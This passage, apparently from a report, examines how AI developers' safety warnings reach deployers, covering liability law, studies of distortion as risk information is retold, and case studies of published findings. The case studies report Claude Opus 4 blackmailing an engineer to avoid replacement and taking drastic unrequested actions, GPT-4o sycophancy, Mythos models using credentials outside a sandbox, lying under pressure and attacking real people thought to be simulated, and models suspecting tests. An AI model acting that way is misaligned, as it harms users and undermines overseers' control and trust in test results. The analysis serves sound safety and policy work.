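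Two of the seven justices objected to the words "should have been aware". Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye argued that a supplier can put a warning in a contract or on a package at almost no cost, so it should not be free to assume that the buyer already knows. Otherwise, each company in a supply chain might assume that the next one knows, and none would give a warning. This objection is even stronger for AI, because a developer can email every account holder for practically nothing.

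The two doctrines differ in how much they demand of the supplier, as the California cases show.

| | Learned intermediary | Sophisticated intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipient | Prescribing doctor | Business that buys a material or part |
| When the supplier can skip the warning | Doctors in general already know the risk | The supplier knows that this buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger |
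| Legal role | Defines whom the manufacturer must warn | A defence that the supplier has to prove |
| If the recipient stays silent | An adequate warning still protects the manufacturer | The supplier is protected only if it actually and reasonably relied on the recipient |

Component makers have a separate defence. They are liable for a finished product only if the component itself was defective and caused the injury, or if they took part in integrating it and the integration caused the defect. This defence would help an AI developer when the danger comes from the deployer's unusual combination of tools and instructions. It would help much less with a hazard the developer found in the model itself, because a dangerous product without an adequate warning counts as defective.

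California's special rule for bulk raw materials is also a poor fit. It requires, among other things, that the buyer substantially change the material and that the supplier play a limited role in the finished product. A deployer that sends requests to a hosted model does not change the model, and the developer's servers produce every answer.

### A hospital and a two-person company

Suppose a developer finds that its model, in conversations of more than 50 messages, sometimes stops telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance. The developer warns its business customers but not their users. One customer is a hospital with its own AI evaluation team, where a nurse or doctor approves every reply the model drafts to patients. Another is a two-programmer company whose health-coaching app lets the model talk to users directly.

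| Reason for relying on the intermediary | Hospital | App company |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Has clinicians, and testers who can repeat the developer's experiment | Can change the software, but may have no medical or testing experience |
| Individual judgement | A clinician checks each reply and can look up the patient's history | Nobody sees a reply before the user does |
| Direct contact | Clinicians already talk to the patients | The app can show a notice to every user at once |

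The hospital is like the prescribing doctor in all three respects. It is also in a position to reduce the risk, as section 6(d) requires, for example by ending conversations after 40 messages or adding emergency advice to every reply. Its clinicians have professional duties to patients whether or not the developer reminds them.

The hospital's expertise may not cover this particular danger, which is the best argument against relying on it. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos, but the evidence did not show that it knew enough about crocidolite. Similarly, an evaluation team can know medicine and software well without knowing that the model's advice gets worse after 50 messages. The developer should therefore warn even its most expert customers.

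The hospital's evaluation team might also receive the warning and never tell the nurses who approve the replies. Those nurses might have hundreds of drafts to check and start approving them after a glance. If the hospital later sent replies automatically, it would be much more like the polio clinics, where nobody assessed the individual patient.

One reason to let the developer rely on the app company to warn users is that a developer may have many thousands of small customers and cannot study all their products. The company also chose to sell a health app, has its own duty to warn its users, and can reach them more easily than the developer can. The ski shop did not need to be an expert in binding design, because the manufacturer had told its staff exactly what to do. Similarly, the app company would need little expertise to follow a warning to "end each conversation after 40 messages, and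 show this emergency notice at the start."

On the other side, the learned intermediary doctrine fits poorly because the app has no equivalent of a doctor's judgement about each patient. The company also has a commercial reason to play down a warning that might drive away subscribers. Because the possible harm is death, the developer could have to do more than send an email under *Webb*. It might ask the company to confirm that it has made the change, and suspend access if the company doesn't reply.

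A developer that hosts its model has less excuse than an asbestos broker did to call warnings infeasible, because it can identify the accounts that still use the affected version. It may also be able to correct the behaviour itself. Warning the app's users directly is harder, since the developer usually has no relationship with them. Too many warnings can also teach people to ignore warnings, a concern the California court has raised about obvious dangers.

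On balance, the hospital is a good intermediary as long as clinicians actually check the replies and the developer describes the specific hazard. The app company can be adequate when the hazard has a simple fix, but the developer should verify that the fix is in place. If reducing the risk takes medical judgement, warning two programmers is probably not enough. The size of the business matters less than whether it can act on the warning, so a two-person company of former doctors might do better than a large retailer.

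### What courts have decided about AI so far

The closest ruling on a model supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker and Google, where the maker's founders had worked on language models. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

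Conway ruled that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that its cloud computing service was necessary to build and run it. The startup's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough on its own. A Google spokesperson said that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

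The order treats the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but excludes claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations from product liability. Conway also allowed the failure-to-warn claim. Garcia only had to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. She did not have to show a habit of heeding warnings.

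A finding that a developer keeps to itself can become evidence against it. Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had identified dangers in the earlier model on which the app was built, and Conway found that this could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective.

The component ruling did not consider whether Google could have met its duty by warning the startup. On the facts alleged, the first half of the *Webb* test might have been easy to meet, because the founders had built the earlier model themselves and almost certainly knew its risks. The second half would have been much harder, because Garcia alleged that the founders left Google to avoid its safety rules, so any reliance on them would be difficult to call reasonable.

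The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which adds that courts have not adopted a general duty for AI companies. The 2026 rulings have been mostly procedural:

- In February, Judge Murphy's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) dealt with a request to coordinate the California lawsuits against OpenAI. The National Law Review counts twelve coordinated cases, with allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.
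- In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide merely because a parallel case was under way in a state court, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced in October. In a Florida case about a university shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. All of these cases concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers directly to the public, so they are unlikely to settle what a developer owes when another business deploys its model.

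Chambers' practice guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) goes further than the courts have, reading *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending design-based product liability from social media to AI systems. That may be right, but a preliminary order from one trial court, in a case that later settled, is weak evidence of a trend. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) is more cautious, concluding only that the app "may be considered" a product.

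### The new EU directive

The EU has answered some of these questions in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A model released before the deadline can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it.

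The directive expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems, in its definition of a product. It exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The factors courts must consider include the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release.

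If the health-coaching app injured a user in the EU, the two programmers could be liable as its manufacturer. The developer could also be liable if a defect in its model made the app defective and the programmers had integrated the model with the developer's consent. If both were liable, the user could claim the full amount from either, and would often claim it from the developer because a two-person company may have no money. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the app's design or from the programmers' instructions to the developer.

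The directive contains no learned or sophisticated intermediary doctrine. A clear warning to the deployer could affect whether the product counts as defective, but according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A deployer's failure to pass on the warning would not reduce what the developer owes the injured person for a defective model, although the developer might recover some of it from the deployer afterwards. A contract between the developer and the deployer cannot limit the injured person's rights either.

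The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The retailer's shopper whose refund is missing would again need another kind of claim. If the harm qualifies and the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

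## How risk information changes as it is retold

Rules that let a supplier warn an intermediary depend on the warning staying intact when it is passed on. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tested how much risk information changes as people retell it, using the example of triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed.

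### The triclosan chains

The study used 15 chains of 7 to 12 people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan. That person then discussed triclosan with a second person, who had read nothing, for as long as they liked. The second person talked to a third, and so on. The researchers analysed the first ten positions. From transcripts of the conversations, they identified 61 units of information, such as a suspected link to heart disease in mice.

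In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Thirteen of them reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. People in the chain also added seven new units, two of which were among the five in the final message. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two steps. After that, each unit had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each retelling. The chains also came to focus on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another.

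The tone of the message lasted better than its content. About 24% of the negative statements remained at the tenth position on the researchers' fitted curves, but only 11% of the positive ones. People also changed the message to fit their own views. Those who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the positive statements, and those who were less worried tended to drop the negative ones. This correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers measured people's views after the conversations, so what people had just heard may have influenced both their opinion and their retelling.

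Listeners' views moved towards the tone of what they heard, with a stronger correlation of 0.55. Moussaïd and colleagues summarised this in a simple model:

new view = old view + 0.45 × (tone of message − old view)

Views of a risk run from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and a message's tone is the negative share of the statements that take a side. A listener at 0.4 who hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.58 and then passes on a more alarming message than before. In simulations of like-minded groups, the message drifted back to the group's original view, even if it started out balanced. A group that begins relaxed about a risk can therefore become more relaxed by discussing it.

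The loss of content is probably worse in this experiment than in most businesses, because the participants had to rely on memory, whereas an engineer can forward a document. The drift in tone seems more likely to carry over to businesses, because a product team that wants to launch an agent next month is a like-minded group.

### Showing people the original again

An obvious remedy is to give people the source. Jagiello and Hills tested this in *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), where 154 people in 14 chains passed on written messages about nuclear energy or food additives. The original documents for each topic contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also read the original documents.

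Seeing the documents made the retelling more accurate. The sixth person distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% in the branch without the documents. But in the nuclear energy chains, messages from people who had read the documents were not significantly less negative than messages from people who hadn't, and they were still more negative than the first message. Seven chains on nuclear energy may have been too few to detect a moderate improvement. The food additive chains showed no significant drift in tone to correct. On both topics, people who said they already knew more about the subject changed their view of the risk less.

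Retelling can spread false reassurance as well as alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. They sent safe signals more readily, whether or not these were true, so false reassurance spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that false reassurance also spread further in the first round, but true warnings overtook it in later rounds. A deployer that has never had an incident is arguably in a similar position to a first-round group, so false reassurance may spread further within it than true warnings.

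### Findings that never reached the drug label

Information can also disappear between experts who keep written records. In "Lost in Transmission", a 2009 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the doctors Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin described facts from the FDA's internal drug reviews that never reached the drugs' labels. FDA reviewers can spend a year on the trial data, but the manufacturer writes the label.

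One of Schwartz and Woloshin's examples is Zometa, a drug for cancer patients with too much calcium in their blood. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Prescription* (2009), a press release about their article, an 8-milligram dose worked no better than a 4-milligram dose in two trials and carried a greater risk of kidney damage and death. The German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief gives the death rates as 33% at the higher dose and 19% at the lower one. The label left out this difference, even when it was revised in 2008. Hohneker, Ericson and colleagues objected in a reply to the journal, *FDA Drug Information That Never Reaches Clinicians* (2010), that Schwartz and Woloshin had made several misleading statements about the drug's first label.

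Their other example, the sleeping pill Lunesta, is closer to the problem with system cards. The label described the drug only as "superior to placebo". According to Molyneux, an editor who wrote about the article on a nursing journal's blog, patients on Lunesta fell asleep 15 minutes faster and slept 37 minutes longer. Those figures were on page 306 of a 403-page FDA review. The medical blog GeriPal notes that the reviewers' uncertainty almost never makes it onto the label either, so doctors rarely learn about it.

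### Press releases and the news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined whether exaggeration in health news began with journalists or in university press releases. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles they described and 668 related news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article, for example if "drinking wine is associated with" cancer became "drinking wine increases" the risk.

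| Exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories if the release exaggerated | Share of news stories if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. The study is observational, so press officers and journalists may have independently exaggerated some of the same findings, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences. Exaggeration did not clearly bring more coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sumner and colleagues also found no evidence that caveats put journalists off, although few releases contained any.

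A developer's launch announcement for an AI model, or the opening summary of the model's system card, is the equivalent of a press release. If AI follows the same pattern, errors in these short texts will spread furthest, because most people downstream will copy from them.

### Summaries written by language models

A deployer can ask a language model to summarise a long system card. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest test of how faithfully models summarise research. It covers 4,900 summaries, written by 10 models, of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by dropping the limits on whom it applies to, moving a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

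For six of the ten models, broad conclusions were significantly more common in the summaries than in the original abstracts. The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had a broad conclusion, and shows how many more of the summaries had one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for no inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
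| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

Medical experts had also written summaries of the full articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Some of these changes hardly matter. DeepSeek's summary counted as broader than the abstract because it changed "was associated" to "is associated" when linking weight-loss surgery to less cancer. Other changes could mislead a doctor. One abstract concluded that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", although that conclusion contained no claim about safety.

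Newer models still change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on single sentences. When asked to rewrite a scientific finding as newspaper copy, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. GPT-5.4 mostly lowered it, while the other two mostly raised it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. These figures are imprecise because human readers often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain.

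*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes the test that most closely resembles a deployer's research. Seven AI systems wrote reports from many sources, and another model scored whether each conclusion was stronger than the cited evidence. The table shows results for five of the systems on the largest set of questions.

| System | Materially overstated conclusions | Of which severely |
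|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The true rates may be lower, because a human reviewer agreed with only 62% of the scoring model's flags in a check of 73 claims. The ranking also differs from the one in 2025, when Claude models were the most faithful. The tasks were different, but deployers still can't assume a brand that did well in one test will do well in the next.

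One likely cause is that the systems did not open most of the documents they cited. Luna opened only 19% and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and they relied on search results for the rest. Reading only a document's own summary carries a similar risk. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. Models may also overrate broad claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that they rated sweeping scientific statements higher than laypeople or experts did.

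### What could happen to a system card

Suppose the furniture retailer asks a model to summarise a system card containing the earlier sample warning, which reported 12 falsely closed complaints in 4,000 test conversations. All 12 occurred under instructions that rewarded speed. The studies suggest that the summary could change the warning in five ways.

| Change | Example from the studies | What the retailer might read |
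|---|---|---|
| Omission: the finding disappears | Deaths at the higher dose of Zometa | Nothing about complaints |
| Lost conditions: the finding stays but its limits go | Dulaglutide without the doses or the 26 weeks | "The model sometimes closes complaints without acting on them." |
| Overgeneralisation: the claim spreads to untested cases | Press releases that applied animal results to people | "AI agents fake finished work." |
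| Amplification: the risk sounds greater | Triclosan chains in which negative statements outlasted positive ones | "The model routinely deceives customers." |
| Reassurance: the risk sounds smaller | False "safe" signals that outran true warnings | "There is a rare glitch when closing complaints." |

Leaving out the condition may do the most practical damage, because the retailer won't know to remove the speed instructions. The word "rare" is almost as bad, because 12 in 4,000 is 0.3%, or about 3,000 false closures in a million conversations if the instructions stay in place.

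Omission is the hardest change for a reader to notice, and it may be the most common when long documents are summarized. *Gavel* (2026) tested summaries of long legal cases against a checklist of 26 items and found that models left out details much more often than they included too many. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date, but no more than 0.12 on any of the three settlement categories. A summary of a system card could give the correct release date but omit the details of a hazard.

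A summary that overstates certainty can sound more alarming or more reassuring than the original, depending on the sentence it changes. "May deceive users" can become "deceives users". System cards also report tests that found nothing, and "we saw no sabotage in 2,000 runs" can become "the model does not sabotage work". As with the retailer's own trials, a clean result does not rule out a rare behaviour.

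Such changes can alter a decision. In a worked example from *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini summarised an earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The summary left out a warning about troubled helicopter and missile programmes and presented an uncertain new project as the main opportunity. A second model gave a neutral view of the company from the full source but an optimistic one from the summary.

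None of these studies used system cards, so nobody can say from them how often a model would distort one.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The best results come from both giving the model the full documents and telling it to match its claims to the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues tested these measures separately and then together on 61 of their questions.

| Materially overstated conclusions | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
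|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Specific instructions probably work better than a general appeal for accuracy, although the two studies that suggest this used different models. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same level of certainty. With these three instructions, certainty changed in 42% of newspaper-style rewrites, down from 64%. The third instruction mainly made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, so many individual sentences were still wrong.

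Advice conflicts on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. In tests by Belem and colleagues, the same setting made changes in certainty more frequent, so a deployer shouldn't rely on it to keep risk information accurate.

Another approach is to generate several summaries, check each against the source and keep the one that overclaims least. The Lockheed Martin example is a single case chosen to illustrate this method. The selected summary came from a different model and had kept the warning, and the reader model's view stayed neutral.

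People who write the first summary of a finding can also become more accurate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that universities' press releases made exaggerated causal claims less often after researchers drew attention to the problem. The study compared releases from before and after, so it cannot show that the attention caused the improvement.

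A sensible procedure for the retailer would be to give the model the entire card and tell it to keep the version, trigger, frequency and stated uncertainty of every hazard. An engineer should then compare each hazard in the summary with the original passage. This comparison won't reveal hazards that the summary left out, so the engineer also needs to read the card's safety sections.

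## Three AI findings followed from developer to deployer

This section traces what happened to three safety findings after developers published them in 2025 and 2026, although three cases cannot show how often such information gets lost. To act on a finding, an engineer at the furniture retailer needs to know the behaviour, how often it occurred, the test conditions, the affected model and setup, the action the developer advises, and what is still uncertain.

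### Claude Opus 4: blackmail and drastic action

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and described the model's safety tests in a *System Card* (2025) of more than 120 pages. In one fictional scenario, the model learned from emails that another AI system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was supposedly having an affair. In 84% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

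The scenario left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read* quotes a passage in which Anthropic, without giving a number, calls such extreme actions rare and difficult to elicit in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones. Anthropic also saw no sign of the tendency in ordinary contexts. "84%" and "rare" can both be right, because the 84% figure comes from one scenario, while "rare" describes everything Anthropic tried. But a reader who sees only one of them will badly misjudge the risk.

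The card's other finding matters more to most deployers, because it depends on instructions they write. The programmer Simon Willison quotes it on his blog. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. This required three conditions: the users were committing egregious wrongdoing, the model could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions in situations that could look ethically questionable.

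A retailer could easily tell its agent to "take initiative to resolve complaints". That instruction alone does not meet the three conditions, but an engineer who knows them can search the instructions for such a phrase and check what the agent has permission to do. The advice to "exercise caution" is weaker, and is close to the "use with caution" that the FDA discourages on drug labels. Advice to remove the phrase, or to stop the agent from emailing outsiders, would have been easier to follow.

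The engineer would also have to find the passage. The section on blackmail starts on page 28 and the one on drastic action on page 44. Suggestions for writing better instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, are on page 78, in a chapter on a different problem.

Anthropic also corrected the card's results for one coding test on 2 September 2025, four weeks after it had published the right numbers in an addendum for the next model, Opus 4.1. A dated list of changes at the front of the card records the correction, but anyone who had copied the figures in May would have had to check that list again to notice.

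### What the news reports kept

News reports preserved more detail than their headlines suggest. The BBC headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* makes the threat of removal sound sufficient to cause blackmail. But the article explains that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, in scenarios that gave it more options. It also describes the model's drastic actions and the kind of prompt that led to them.

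*Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) included "in a fictional test" in its opening summary but replaced the 84% with "often". The summary also specified that early versions of Opus 4 had complied with dangerous requests when their instructions were harmful, and that Anthropic later reduced the problem. Fortune (2025) also reported that the model had shown unethical reasoning when it had survival-like goals and no ethical options.

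The Decoder introduced a subtler error about why Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic explained in the card that it applied ASL-3 as a provisional precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Decoder's report opened by stating that Anthropic was treating the model as safety-critical after tests revealed blackmail, escape attempts and whistleblowing. The next paragraph covered the ASL-3 decision, so a reader would naturally conclude that the blackmail had led to the stricter safeguards.

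The Decoder did explain that the safeguards target weapons risks, so a careful reader could have worked this out. But if the retailer believes Anthropic added ASL-3 because of the blackmail, it may assume the new safeguards prevent blackmail and take no precautions of its own.

### GPT-4o: doubts that stayed inside OpenAI

In the second case, the developer had a warning sign before release and told nobody outside the company. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users to win their approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according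 to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

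OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may also have combined to make the model sycophantic. It had altered how the model learned from user feedback, used memory and handled recent data. The difficulty is the same as in Neumann and Singh's blended soup, except that here all the ingredients belonged to the developer.

OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It admitted that its release notes contained too little information. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. It published its full account on 2 May. Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first statement thin but compared the full account to a good report on a service outage.

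In the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user objects that OpenAI's description of its adjustments as making GPT-4o "more intuitive and effective" gave no idea of how the model would behave from day to day. The user also calls a post on Twitter insufficient. A release note that gives only the purpose of a change doesn't help a deployer much either, because it leaves out the behaviour to watch for.

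OpenAI then promised to announce changes to the models in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain known limitations when it announced incremental updates. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* kept most of this but changed two details. It says OpenAI promised to be more forthcoming about known limitations in new models, but OpenAI had described that as its existing practice for major launches and promised to extend it to small updates. The article also says testers were told to focus on tone and style, while OpenAI said some testers were more concerned about those things. The first change matters more, because a deployer who relied on the newsletter would not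 know to expect a list of limitations with each small update.

The promise is not evidence that OpenAI kept it in later release notes. Outsiders can check whether a note has a passage on limitations, but not whether the passage is complete, because they don't know what OpenAI had found. The promise is also weak because it covers only "known" limitations. In April, a few of OpenAI's testers felt that something was wrong, and a company could honestly decide that this was not a known limitation. To cover such a case, the promise would have to include unresolved doubts: "Some testers found this version's tone unusual, and we have not tested for excessive agreement."

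In its account, OpenAI also covers only ChatGPT and does not explain whether businesses that used GPT-4o in their own products received the same changes. A retailer with a GPT-4o agent would have needed to find that out first.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: the choice of comparison

The third finding is mostly good news. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, and tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the new model, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

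| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 did this about a twelfth as often as Mythos 5, but about as often as Opus 5.5. A business moving from Mythos 5 would see a large improvement, but one already using Opus 5.5 should expect no change. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, gives only the direction of the change, though the summary below it adds that the tests were controlled.

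The 3.1% is also a share of test scenarios, not of ordinary tasks, so the retailer can't multiply it by a million conversations to estimate its number of incidents. Its agent might never have a reason to look for outside credentials, or the retailer's sandbox might be weaker than the one in the test.

The model name in a finding may not identify every model affected. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The furniture retailer would therefore almost certainly use Fable, and might skip a news story about Mythos even though the finding probably applies to its own agent.

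Some requests to Fable are answered by an older model. Pogorelec reports that when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic supplies an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, and for biology it uses Opus 5. A deployer with customers in both fields would need the safety findings for all three models. Developers can also confuse the models' names. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures in which "Mythos" should have been "Fable".

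A model with a good overall rating can still have a specific problem. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The 39% result in the later sandbox comparison came from the same model. Both can be true because the overall rating covers many behaviours, including deception and helping users to misuse the model. A deployer whose agent has access to passwords would need to know the sandbox result.

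In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the version in between, Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false. If the retailer's instructions tell the agent to describe every sofa as the last one in stock, this finding is more relevant to the retailer than anything about sandboxes. The headlines about the next version, however, focused on sandboxes and bug hunting.

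### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic cautioned in its Mythos 5.2 results that the model's behaviour in real use is harder to predict because it voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a developer can report its results accurately and completely and still understate the risk.

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published this figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports it in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model may consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual.

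The second figure is Anthropic's own and comes from a review that looks for signs of test awareness inside the model as well as in its written reasoning. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, reviewers linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made. This measure is closer to what a deployer needs, but a deployer still can't tell from it whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

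A simple calculation shows why that matters:

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of test runs in which suspicion affects the model's behaviour, a is the rate of the hazardous behaviour in those runs, and u is the rate in all other runs. If suspicion completely suppresses the behaviour, a is zero, and an observed rate of 3.1% means that u is about 5.4% when s is 43% and about 78% when s is 96%. These results show how much a reported rate can depend on something the developer has not measured. They are not estimates of the real risk, because neither share comes from the sandbox test and the 96% does not measure an effect on behaviour.

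The effect could also go the other way. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

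A model that wrongly believes it is in a test may therefore do things it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. This is sensible for deployers too, since the retailer's agent could mistake a real shopper for part of a test.

cheema argues that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, although Anthropic has been open about the general problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The caveat would be more useful if the developer made its tests more realistic and reported how much the rate changed. Without such a comparison, the retailer should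 treat 3.1% as a result from one test and keep its own limits on what the agent can access.

### What survived in the headlines

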